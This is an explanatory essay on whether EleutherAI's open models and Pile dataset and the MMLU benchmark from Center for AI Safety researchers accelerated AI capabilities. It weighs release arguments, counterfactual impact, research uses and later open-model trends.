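# Did safety nonprofits' benchmarks and open models speed up AI capabilities?

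## What capabilities spillover is, and which organisations are accused of it

Capabilities spillover is an advance in the general abilities of AI systems that results from work meant to make AI safer. These abilities, or "capabilities", include reasoning, coding and recalling knowledge, whether or not the system is safe. Some researchers call such an advance a "capabilities externality". Most people who worry about it believe that sufficiently powerful AI could do catastrophic harm and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably, so anything that brings such systems closer leaves less time for safety work. The usual complaint is that spillover shortens "timelines", which are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed humans at most work.

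Yet people with these fears built several of the tools that the AI industry later adopted. EleutherAI, a group that began on a chat server in 2020, published a large collection of training text called the Pile and a series of open language models. Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco, was the first author of MMLU, an exam that became a standard way to measure language models. None of these is a safety method, and their makers knew when they released them that a company with no interest in safety could use any of them to build a better product.

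### Models, datasets and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It contains a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly when the predictions are wrong. After enough rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned about grammar, facts and reasoning.

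The long first stage of this process is pretraining. It runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone also has to collect the text, clean it and remove duplicates to make a usable pretraining dataset. A developer that has paid for all this can keep the model's weights private and sell access to the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020, or publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and further train a model with open weights.

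A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with four possible answers to each question. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100. The right answer is 76. A model that guesses at random scores 25% on average. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported a score of 43.9% for the largest version of GPT-3.

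Researchers call a released model, dataset, benchmark or piece of code an artifact. Each kind can be used for both safety research and capabilities work. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights to work out what happens inside it, and a start-up can use the same weights to avoid the cost of pretraining. Stella Biderman told a US Senate forum, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, that a public dataset lets anyone check whether a model is inventing something or repeating what it read. The same dataset saves a rival developer the work of collecting one. Hendrycks and colleagues used the exam to show that GPT-3 did little better than chance on some questions of law and morality, and that its confidence could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. Both findings matter for safety, but a developer mainly learns from the overall score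 whether its new model knows more than its last one.

Safety and capabilities research also overlap in training methods. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that pretraining makes models more accurate and also helps with safety goals such as robustness, the ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs. They define a capabilities externality by comparing two ways to improve model A's score on a safety measure. Model B scores better but is otherwise no more capable than A, while model C scores better and is also more capable in general. The externality is the rise in general capability from A to C. They do not treat that rise as bad in itself, since a more capable model may avoid accidents that a weaker one would cause. But it may also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it, so C's effect on overall safety is less clear than B's.

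This definition suits a new training method better than a dataset or an exam, because researchers can train a model with and without the method and measure safety and capabilities each time. A dataset such as the Pile has no safety score, and it affects capabilities only through what other people do with it. Most of the difficulty in judging these cases comes from that indirect effect.

### EleutherAI

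Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. OpenAI had recently described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, but had not released it, and the three wanted to replicate it in the open. Looking back on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) described a hobby project for "a few bored nerds" who had access to many of Google's AI chips, were waiting out the pandemic, and did not really expect to get very far. But they released The Pile at the end of 2020, the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022.

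EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 because, it said, most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour working week. Leahy and Black stepped down to run Conjecture, their new company for research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend), though Leahy joined the institute's board. Biderman became executive director. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* named the funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda, Canva and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Several of these funders sell AI products or the computing power to run them. EleutherAI also said in its announcement that plenty of others were now training and releasing large models, so it could turn to studying them, which was why it had wanted the models.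 Today it has 15 full- and part-time staff and works on open-source infrastructure, the science of how models learn, and safety.

Members of EleutherAI give different accounts of how far the original effort was a safety project. The 2021 retrospective describes safety research as "always a primary motivation". EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* bases its whole case for release on safety, arguing that a public GPT-3-like model would be good for society on balance because it would let more people do safety research. The post notes that it does not cover every member's beliefs. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), all participants, recall in *EleutherAI* that the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, who wanted a model as capable as GPT-3 to be open to public use, study and scrutiny. The server had no formal membership, and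 one section was for alignment. Phang and colleagues still judged it more deeply involved in alignment than comparable open groups such as BigScience and LAION, which seems fair given how little those groups did on the subject.

The personal recollections in the retrospective are more mixed. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who couldn't get access to GPT-3, came to see how people on a chat server could dare to copy it, and became interested in AI safety only after arriving. Laurence Golding, a web developer, was bored and came over from Reddit. Horace He wrote that the people who stayed had "nothing in common but an interest in pushing AI research forward". Biderman later told the Senate forum that the founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had stifled both innovation and research on the technology's capabilities, limitations and biases.

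The word "spillover" only partly fits EleutherAI, because it suggests a side effect, and the group's announced goal was to make a GPT-3-like model publicly available. The members who cared most about alignment probably saw wider access to the technology as a downside they accepted for the sake of the research, while for others it was much of the attraction.

### The Center for AI Safety and MMLU

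Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022. It conducts safety research, trains new safety researchers and advocates safety standards, according to its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. Outside the field it is best known for its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

MMLU is older than the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in September 2020 with six co-authors from Berkeley, Columbia, the University of Chicago and the University of Illinois. Calling MMLU "a safety nonprofit's benchmark" is therefore imprecise. The center's catalogue of its papers, *AI Safety Research*, includes work that Hendrycks published as far back as 2016, but not MMLU.

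That correction does not fully answer the complaint. Hendrycks was already working on safety in 2020, and three of the MMLU co-authors (Steven Basart, Andy Zou and Mantas Mazeika) appear on many later papers in the CAIS catalogue. CAIS has also co-produced general tests since then. It labels Humanity's Last Exam, EnigmaEval and the Remote Labor Index "Capability Benchmark" on the same catalogue page where it commits not to pursue research that makes models safer by making them more capable. The labels and the commitment are consistent if measuring an ability does nothing to increase it, but critics doubt this because they think developers improve what they can measure. Similar questions arise about Epoch AI, which made the FrontierMath test, and METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

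### Three quantities

People who argue about these artifacts often fail to separate three quantities: how much an artifact advanced capabilities, how much it advanced safety, and how much of each advance would have happened without it.

Advancing capabilities can mean helping a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) build something better than anything before, or helping everyone else catch up. Researchers call the second kind diffusion, meaning the spread of models, data, code and insights from one developer to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this distinction for distillation, a technique in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because distillation needs a stronger model, it cannot directly improve the best models, but it can speed up the spread of their capabilities. Much the same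 is true of an open model that is weaker than the best private ones.

Spreading existing capabilities more widely could still help advance the most capable models. In the online discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, participants considered the view that published weights are more useful for safety research, because much of that research consists of verifying the properties of a finished model. They also considered a case in which release would matter a great deal for capabilities. If AI is already close to human-level generality and lacks only the right surrounding software to let a model plan and use tools, open weights let far more people look for that software cheaply. People's views of how harmful a release is therefore depend partly on how close they think the danger is.

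The safety gain is no easier to estimate. It includes experiments that researchers could not have run without the weights, and people like Purohit who took up the subject because of a project. Its size also depends on whether lessons from a 2021 model still hold for much stronger systems, and opinions on that differ widely.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the artifact. Suppose a public dataset saves a company six months of work, but another group would have published a comparable dataset two months later. Without the first dataset, the company would have waited two months and used the substitute, so the dataset brought its model forward by about two months. The speed-up is whichever is shorter, the time the company would have needed to do the work itself or the time until somebody else released an equivalent. Defenders of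 open releases often use this reasoning, called the replaceability argument, to claim that a release does little harm because someone else would soon have released much the same thing.

But the same argument reduces the benefit as well as the harm, because if a substitute was two months away, safety researchers would also have had it in two months. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to show that the substitute would have served companies but not researchers. EleutherAI made roughly this claim. It held that well-funded organisations could build GPT-3-like models regardless, while researchers with few resources would be shut out unless somebody published one. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what particular organisations would have done, and it needs its own evidence.

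Even with good estimates of all this, people would still have to make a judgement, because there is no agreed way to weigh a month of shorter timelines against a year of better interpretability research.

### Why downloads and citations do not settle it

The figures that are easy to find measure use. EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 papers from its research. These figures show that people wanted what the group made, but a download count doesn't show whether they were probing a model for hidden knowledge, building a sales chatbot or following a tutorial.

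Citations have the same weakness. In *UL2* (2022), a Google team reported that its new general-purpose model scored 39.2% on MMLU, against 27.5% for an adapted version of the company's older T5 model. This is the kind of industry use critics have in mind, and it shows that the team used MMLU to compare models. But nobody can tell from this comparison whether the team would have built UL2 differently without MMLU, which was one of a series of tests in the paper.

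Sorting the citing papers into safety work and capabilities work would help somewhat, although a single paper that makes training cheaper for everybody may matter more than a hundred minor ones. Sorting still wouldn't show what would have happened if the benchmark or model had not been released. Heavy use might even suggest that the release made less difference, because it is a sign of strong demand, which somebody else would have been more likely to meet.

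Citation counts can also be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how companies develop the most advanced models. Biderman told the Senate forum that even companies that publish their models increasingly withhold essential training details. A frontier developer could train on a public dataset without citing it.

### Misuse is a separate harm

Capabilities spillover differs from misuse, in which somebody uses a released model to do harm, for instance by writing scam messages or propaganda. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of the international safety report, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are public. But a fraudster who uses an open model does not make any AI system more capable, whereas a laboratory may use the same model to find a better training method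 without intending any harm. Critics can also argue that an exam like MMLU causes spillover, even though it is of little use to a criminal.

Critics object to open models both because the models themselves might be dangerous and because releasing them might cause spillover, and a reply to one objection can be mistaken for a reply to the other. EleutherAI, for example, argued that models of GPT-3's size were not dangerous enough to end the world, since GPT-3 already existed and had not done so. This is a reasonable reply to someone who fears what the released model might do, but it doesn't address the spillover concern, which is whether the release helped anyone build the next model sooner.

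## GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B: open models in the style of GPT-3

EleutherAI set out to reproduce GPT-3 but never fully succeeded. Instead, it released four smaller models with much the same design. Two versions of GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, appeared in March 2021, and GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy*. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, came out on 9 February 2022. Phang and colleagues wrote that each was the largest public English model of its type at the time, excluding an 11-billion-weight model that did worse than much smaller ones.

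The best private models were far bigger. GPT-3 had about 65 times as many weights as the larger GPT-Neo, 29 times as many as GPT-J and nine times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. GPT-3 was also getting old, since OpenAI had published its paper in mid-2020, as VentureBeat reported. By the time Black, Biderman and colleagues described their model in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), other developers had built models with more than 500 billion weights. Theirs was the thirteenth largest dense language model they knew of, meaning one that uses all its weights on every word.

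Size is only a rough guide to ability, so Black and colleagues also ran the models on standard tests. OpenAI sold several versions of GPT-3 without confirming their sizes, so the sizes below for Curie and DaVinci are estimates by Leo Gao of EleutherAI. The scores are percentages of correct answers when the model is given no worked examples.

| Test | GPT-J (6B) | GPT-3 Curie (about 6.7B) | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 DaVinci (about 175B) |
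|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: guess the last word of a passage | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag: pick the sensible continuation | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| ARC Challenge: school science questions | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |

GPT-J was about as good as the GPT-3 version of its own size, and GPT-NeoX-20B performed between Curie and DaVinci. It trailed DaVinci most in general knowledge, but EleutherAI's models did better than GPT-3 at arithmetic. GPT-NeoX-20B was a modest advance even among open models. Meta had recently released a 13-billion-weight model in its FairSeq series, and GPT-NeoX-20B beat it on 22 of 32 evaluations, lost on four and roughly tied on six.

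So a company that only cared about the quality of the generated text could pay to use a better model from OpenAI. EleutherAI's model was weaker, but people could inspect, retrain and run it without asking permission.

### The case for release

Leahy set out the group's reasons in 2021, in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. EleutherAI's main argument there is about access, and it has several premises:

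- The first AI able to transform society may be little more than a scaled-up version of existing language models.
- Nobody understands well enough how larger language models could become dangerous.
- Some abilities worth studying only show up in large models. Small ones, for example, gain little from seeing a few worked examples of a task.
- Research on a model's internals requires the weights themselves.
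- Models of GPT-3's size are not yet dangerous enough to make such research reckless.

If all this is right, researchers with little money should get a large model soon, while studying one is still safe. That's a good argument for giving safety researchers the weights, but to justify giving them to everyone else, EleutherAI needed a different argument, that secrecy could achieve little.

EleutherAI believed that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that it was enough to take a known design and make it much bigger. Leahy liked to repeat a remark about the atomic bomb, that "the only secret was that it was possible". Anyone with enough money could then build a similar model, and OpenAI itself had estimated its lead over imitators at six months at best. EleutherAI listed six projects that were already building very large models, among them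 Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese models PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0. It added that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause more than 99% of the harm from such technology. If those actors can get a model anyway, withholding one mostly hurts the people who would study it.

Neither 99% figure comes with a calculation, so both are best read as "nearly all". EleutherAI also used "damage" to mean both the race that the paper set off among developers, which is a question of spillover, and what malicious people might do with a finished model. The claim that the paper gave away the secret is quite convincing about the race among large companies. It is less so about misuse, because many malicious people could download a model but could never have trained one themselves.

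The group also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, just about anyone could. In January 2021, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, had pledged the chips, but a worldwide chip shortage then delayed the project for months. Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks. The project showed that the necessary skill was no longer confined to a few companies, but it still depended on donated hardware that was hard to get.

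EleutherAI's remaining argument was that withholding a model does not provide security. In response to worries that language models would flood public debate with propaganda, it argued that hiding the models would leave society no better at spotting it. It compared the models to Photoshop, which had not led anyone to try banning research on image manipulation. It also suspected companies of security theatre, since selling access through a controlled interface cost them little while troll farms and recommendation algorithms did more harm. Black and colleagues later added that the people who objected to release were happy to use such models themselves and only wanted to stop others. These arguments concern misuse, and they depend on the claim that secrecy had already failed, because if release could be delayed by two years, society could use that time to build defences.

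EleutherAI did say it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large" model, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. That is about 5,700 times as many weights as GPT-3 has, so the limit ruled out nothing the group could have built. Leahy has since described the policy in stricter terms. He says that under his leadership EleutherAI never thought everything should be open, and would not release a model or a finding that pushed the capabilities frontier. That rule is much more useful because it bases the decision on what others already have.

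### Why the group expected little acceleration

Appendix C of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper contains the most direct discussion of spillover. Black and colleagues accept that their release might accelerate capabilities research but judge that the benefits outweigh this risk. They expected the effect to be small because the organisations pushing hardest on capabilities already had more powerful models. They also thought the most valuable knowledge was that scaling worked at all. Once this was known, in their view, one implementation was about as good as another, and many groups had produced one within two years.

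Black and colleagues also argued that a public model would mainly help people with less money and equipment. They said that large laboratories employed far more people to develop new capabilities than to work on ethics or alignment, while small laboratories and independent researchers could not afford to train a large model. They limited their conclusion to "the particular circumstances of this release" and did not offer it as a general defence of openness.

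The point about frontier developers was correct about the weights, since a laboratory with a 500-billion-weight model gains very little from downloading one with 20 billion. But laboratories can also learn from how others train their models, and the paper described the training in detail, including the full list of settings and the code. The argument also leaves out companies that had no large model of their own. A free one could be very useful to them, and they were "people who have less funding" just as much as the graduate students the group had in mind.

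It is also doubtful that making a model public shifts the balance towards safety. Most people in the large laboratories worked on capabilities, but so did most machine learning researchers outside them. The release would favour safety only if outside safety researchers had less access to the models they needed than outside capabilities researchers did. That may have been true of interpretability researchers, who needed model weights, while many capabilities researchers could pay to use GPT-3 without them.

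The appendix goes on to list safety research that the model might support, such as studying a model's inner workings, using a language model to judge how well another system's behaviour matches human values, and getting a model to write out an "internal monologue" so that people can follow its reasoning. Black and colleagues warned that one other idea, using models to help with alignment research, could speed up capabilities too. With hindsight, safety work on some of the other ideas could also have led to general advances. Developers now routinely use language models to grade other models during training, and reasoning models that write out long chains of intermediate steps are among the most capable systems available.

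### Leahy's defence and a finding held back

By 2022 Leahy was running Conjecture, which keeps its research private by default. When an interviewer asked him about EleutherAI's record, he said releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake". He didn't think it was one, but he considered people who disagreed perfectly sane. He mentioned in its favour the interpretability papers that used the model, the safety group Redwood Research's work with GPT-Neo, and what he had learned by training large models, which helped him set up Conjecture.

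That last benefit is easy to underrate. Leahy recalled alignment researchers asking why he couldn't use GPT-2, OpenAI's older and smaller public model, and challenging him to name three experiments that needed a bigger one. He said he could have named three, but the point was to study these systems very closely and see what turned up. This is a reasonable account of exploratory science, but the benefit is hard to weigh against the downsides because the same argument applies to nearly any model anyone might want to build.

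He also rejected the charge that EleutherAI had drawn the industry's attention to scaling. He said that researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood GPT-3's importance almost at once, and that only people in the alignment community had missed it. That is plausible for those three laboratories, but it applies less to the start-ups, students and hobbyists who first used a large model because EleutherAI released one.

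Leahy's strongest evidence that EleutherAI took spillover seriously is that, by his account, it discovered at least two capabilities advances before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. For example, if a shop has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, a model is more likely to arrive at 9 if it first writes "23 minus 20 is 3" than if it answers straight away. The technique is free to use, works on a finished model and greatly improves results on mathematics and logic, so if any advance was worth withholding, this one was. Leahy did not say what the other discovery was.

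The claim to have been first rests on his recollection, though he said he had shown an early draft to somebody outside the group, who he believed was the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The idea did not stay secret. Google researchers published closely related work on step-by-step "scratchpads" in late 2021 and chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, and EleutherAI published its own version too. Holding back an idea delays it only until somebody else has it, so the replaceability argument applies to secrets as well as to releases. The episode shows that the group was willing to hold something back, but doing so probably delayed the idea very little.

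Secrecy was also hard to reconcile with how EleutherAI worked. Phang and colleagues write that discussion on the group's chat server was public by default. They admit that the group reviewed its major releases for dangerous ideas but could not review every conversation, so it had to rely on members' good sense. They also complain that outsiders sometimes took ideas from the server without credit, and worry that company laboratories could carry them out faster. When a well-equipped laboratory picks up an idea from a public chat, that is also capabilities spillover, though the volunteers treated it as a problem of academic manners. This kind of spillover doesn't show up in download counts or citations.

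EleutherAI also could not control what the people it had trained did next. In 2022 Louis Castricato, who co-wrote that account, set up CarperAI to spread reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers that made ChatGPT possible. EleutherAI wrote that CarperAI wanted every university and industry laboratory to be able to use the method. Phang and colleagues described CarperAI as a laboratory within EleutherAI, but Leahy insisted that it was independent. He said that several open-source groups that had split off from EleutherAI, or were distantly related to it, believed in releasing everything, and that he strongly disagreed with them.

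Leahy has since moved further towards restricting AI. He is now US executive director of ControlAI, which campaigns for policies to keep the development of superintelligent AI from ending in disaster. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* still describes him as the founder of the community that built the first open-source large language models. He does not seem to see a contradiction, and there isn't one under the rule he gives for EleutherAI, which calls for different policies for a model far behind the frontier and for a superintelligence.

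### Why it stopped at 20 billion weights

EleutherAI had planned to build a model of GPT-3's full size next. According to its own account of its second year, the plan stalled because several leaders left for jobs elsewhere after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, and the remaining members mostly worked on projects run by other organisations. The group had been teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free, and for a while members wondered whether EleutherAI was finished.

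By the time EleutherAI regrouped in late 2022, others were releasing larger models. GPT-NeoX-20B, once the largest freely available language model, was now in a three-way tie for sixth, and the largest matched GPT-3. The group therefore felt free to turn from training large models to studying them.

The decision to stop fits what EleutherAI had said about its motives. An organisation that cared mainly about having the biggest open model would have tried to regain that position. But EleutherAI had lost many of the people who could have trained a bigger model, so it gave up less by stopping than it might seem. It also did not present the decision as a safety measure.

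### What researchers learned from the models

The access argument was a prediction, and researchers have since produced enough work to check it. Black and colleagues listed seven papers and posts that the release of earlier public models had made possible. Several relied on EleutherAI's models, but the list also includes a 2020 post about GPT-2, written before GPT-Neo existed, on the "logit lens", a way of reading a model's half-formed predictions layer by layer.

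The best-known paper is by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who wanted to find where a model stores a fact. They scrambled the model's input so that it no longer gave the right location for, say, the Eiffel Tower. Then they restored its internal values one at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. After finding the important layers, they could overwrite a weight matrix so that the model consistently placed the tower in Rome. The work requires reading and changing a model's internals, which OpenAI's customers could not do. Leahy had this paper in mind when he defended the release of GPT-J.

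Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied memorisation by giving models the beginning of a passage from the training data and checking whether the models continued it word for word. Larger models did so more often, and it was also more likely when the passage was repeated many times in the training data or the prompt was longer. Memorisation matters for privacy and copyright. To study it, the researchers needed related models of different sizes and the text used to train them, both of which EleutherAI had published.

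Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J was better at arithmetic problems whose numbers appeared often in its training data. Some of its apparent skill at arithmetic may therefore be memorization, and Black and colleagues saw no reason to think their own GPT-NeoX-20B or GPT-3 was different. They could not check GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released its training data.

Biderman told the Senate forum that hundreds of researchers had used the three models to study how language models behave. The results above are groundwork, and none is a method for controlling a dangerous AI system. But outsiders could not have done this work through OpenAI's interface, so the access argument holds up well on this point.

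It is a weaker argument for releasing large models. Much of the research used GPT-J or the GPT-Neo models, which fit on cheaper equipment. GPT-NeoX-20B was cheapest to run on a pair of high-end graphics cards or a single workstation card, and retraining it took considerably more computing power. Black and colleagues had also hoped that people would study how the model changed during training, so they saved copies at regular intervals. Almost a year later, EleutherAI reported that it had received "zero serious requests" for them. The models that safety researchers used most may therefore not have been those closest to the frontier, which suggests that EleutherAI could have had much of the benefit with less of the risk.

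### Commercial products

Businesses also used the models. EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B a week before it published the weights, and in the meantime sent people to goose.ai, a new commercial service from CoreWeave and Anlatan. CoreWeave, which had donated the chips for training, was now selling access to the model. Anlatan also ran NovelAI, a story-writing service that used versions of GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Biderman's Senate statement links to an Amazon post on how another company, Mantium, got GPT-J to respond quickly enough for its customers. In 2023 the software company Databricks turned GPT-J into an assistant called Dolly by training it further on a small set of instructions and answers.

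None of these products came near the frontier. They are cases of diffusion, in which firms without a large model of their own got one sooner and more cheaply, and often adapted it in ways that OpenAI might not have allowed. Mozilla's admiring profile *Stella Biderman* credits her models with having "paved the way" for the boom in open generative AI. Mozilla meant this as praise, but a critic could use the same words as an accusation. Such a profile is weak evidence of how much the models changed, though, because it doesn't consider what else would have been available without them.

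The project may also have sped up AI capabilities by helping CoreWeave learn to build computing clusters. CoreWeave built one for the project, and EleutherAI's volunteers spent two weeks working out how to make it run properly. CoreWeave later became one of OpenAI's major suppliers of computing power. It would surely have learned to build such clusters anyway, and it is unclear how much having EleutherAI as an early customer sped this up.

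### Rotary embeddings

EleutherAI's clearest influence on frontier models was through methods. A transformer, the kind of network behind all these models, compares each word in a passage with the words before it to determine which ones matter for its next prediction. The comparison ignores how far apart the words are, so the designer has to supply each word's position. GPT-3 learned a separate list of numbers for every position in the text and added it to the numbers representing the word there.

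Rotary position embeddings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues published in 2021, encode a word's position by rotation. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the method treats each pair of numbers as an arrow on a flat surface. For a word at position m, it turns the arrow for pair i through an angle of m × θᵢ, where θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d) and d is the length of the list. When the model compares this word with one at position n, the rotations affect the result only through the difference between their angles, which depends on n − m. Words 5 and 8 therefore have the same relative position as words 105 and 108, and the model doesn't have to relearn that relation for each place in the text. The arrows for early pairs turn quickly and help distinguish neighbouring words, while those for later pairs turn slowly and help represent longer distances.

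Rotary embeddings were invented outside EleutherAI. The group tested them, used them in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, and publicized them. Black and colleagues reported that it was most efficient to rotate only the first quarter of each list of numbers. To document the group's early role, Phang and colleagues cite a 2021 tweet in which Biderman has an imaginary reader remark that EleutherAI "sure hypes rotary embeddings a lot". The method is now standard, and the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models all use it or a variant.

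GPT-J also introduced a faster layout for the layers of a transformer. Each layer has an attention part, which compares words with one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Normally the feed-forward part runs after the attention part. Ben Wang, who built GPT-J with Aran Komatsuzaki, ran both at once and added the results together, which reduced communication between chips and let the system process about 15% more text in the same time. Google used this layout, along with rotary embeddings, in PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model that it announced in April 2022, and its researchers credited GPT-J for the layout.

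This is a problem for the claim in Appendix C that frontier developers would not benefit because they had stronger models, which was true only of the weights. Google had no use for a 6-billion-weight model, but it could use a better way of training its own. The gain was modest, and Google's engineers might well have found the same shortcut or read Su's paper without any help.

People also took their knowledge to frontier labs. Wang joined OpenAI to work on language models, and Gao joined to continue his alignment research.

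### Access for everyone

The simplest objection to the access argument came up in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Räuker's post *How harmful are improvements in AI?* A member of EleutherAI had explained the group's view that its models were too far behind the frontier to contribute more than very little to dangerous capabilities, and that there was a significant chance that useful alignment research needed large models. The critic agreed that open models helped safety research, but argued that they could also help researchers who don't care about alignment, causing "accidental acceleration".

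The critic is right that everyone gets the same access, but some people benefit from it more than others. A researcher at Google who wants to improve language models already has a better one, while a student who wants to see how a model stores facts may have no other model to study. The objection applies most to people outside the big laboratories who want to build products or improve training methods. They outnumbered alignment researchers many times over, and one of them might well find something that the laboratories would copy.

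EleutherAI could instead have given the weights only to researchers who applied and explained their plans, as Meta did with its 175-billion-parameter OPT model three months after GPT-NeoX-20B. Most of the safety papers would probably still have appeared. But someone would have had to judge the applications, which a volunteer group was poorly equipped to do, and the scheme would have shut out unknown newcomers, including the sort of people who had built EleutherAI. It would also not have slowed the spread of training methods, since those were in the papers and the code.

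### Open models in 2026

Open models are no longer far behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) described as competitive with the top American models. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, responded that open development risks making AI "ungovernable". He added that he might be fine with open models at this level of risk, and was mainly surprised that the Chinese government was fine with them.

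Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between the best open and closed models at about four months. On one widely used index, the top four models at the start of September were closed and the next four were open. The American government had recently debated banning open models and decided against it.

A four-month gap is much smaller than the one in February 2022, when the best open model was still weaker than a closed model that was twenty months old. EleutherAI claimed that its release could not help the leaders much, and that claim depended on the larger gap. The same argument does not work for a company that publishes a model today, because a model four months behind may contain something the leaders lack, and rivals slightly further back can use it to catch up.

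The case for access has also changed. Safety researchers can now download models far more capable than GPT-NeoX-20B, and no longer need a nonprofit to train them. But Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers who want to repeat the studies of memorisation or arithmetic need to know what a model was trained on, so GPT-J is still more useful for this work than many of the models that have replaced it.

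## The Pile: an open training dataset that companies used

EleutherAI trained all of its GPT-3-style models on the Pile, a collection of text that it assembled and released at the end of 2020. The Pile contains 825 gibibytes of text (about 886 gigabytes), or roughly 300 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI's 2025 paper announcing a successor, described the original as by far the largest pretraining dataset that its own creators had ever released. A released model loses most of its value to companies once a better one comes out, but companies can use a dataset to build better models, and several used the Pile to do so.

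### What EleutherAI put in it

Developers in 2020 took most of their text from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages whose quality varies widely. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, proposed mixing in many smaller and better sources, because earlier work suggested that models trained on more varied text cope better with unfamiliar subjects. They combined 22 sources, 14 of which they had newly prepared or extended. These are the eight that made up most of the training text, plus Wikipedia:

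| Source | Size (GiB) | Times a model sees it per full pass | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC: filtered web pages | 227 | 1 | 18.1% |
| PubMed Central: medical papers | 90 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Books3: books from a pirate library | 101 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
| OpenWebText2: pages that Reddit users liked | 63 | 2 | 10.0% |
| Preprints in mathematics, physics and computer science | 56 | 2 | 9.0% |
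| GitHub: computer code | 95 | 1 | 7.6% |
| FreeLaw: court opinions | 51 | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| Stack Exchange: questions and answers | 32 | 2 | 5.1% |
| English Wikipedia | 6 | 3 | 1.5% |

The other 13 include patents, film subtitles, philosophy papers and Enron employees' emails. Gao and colleagues repeated the sources they thought were best, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. With the repeats, the Pile comes to 1,254 GiB. Wikipedia's 6.4 GiB appears three times, which makes it 1.5% of the total, about twice its share without repeats. Web pages appear only once, so their share falls from 27.5% to 18.1%.

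Gao and colleagues chose many of the Pile's sources to give models particular abilities. They hoped that a model trained on plenty of code would write it better than GPT-3, which could write some although OpenAI had not deliberately collected any for its training. They added mathematics problems because large language models were bad at mathematics. Since they were aiming for improvements in both, it is hard to call those improvements a side effect of the Pile.

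### The work it saved

Turning web pages into training text is tedious. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes how Microsoft and Nvidia did it for a 530-billion-weight model. They downloaded two snapshots of Common Crawl and extracted the text, but only about a quarter of the documents were in English and not empty. They then trained a classifier to score writing quality and used the scores to discard around 80% of the remaining documents. After that, they removed near-copies and deleted passages that overlapped with the tests they planned to run.

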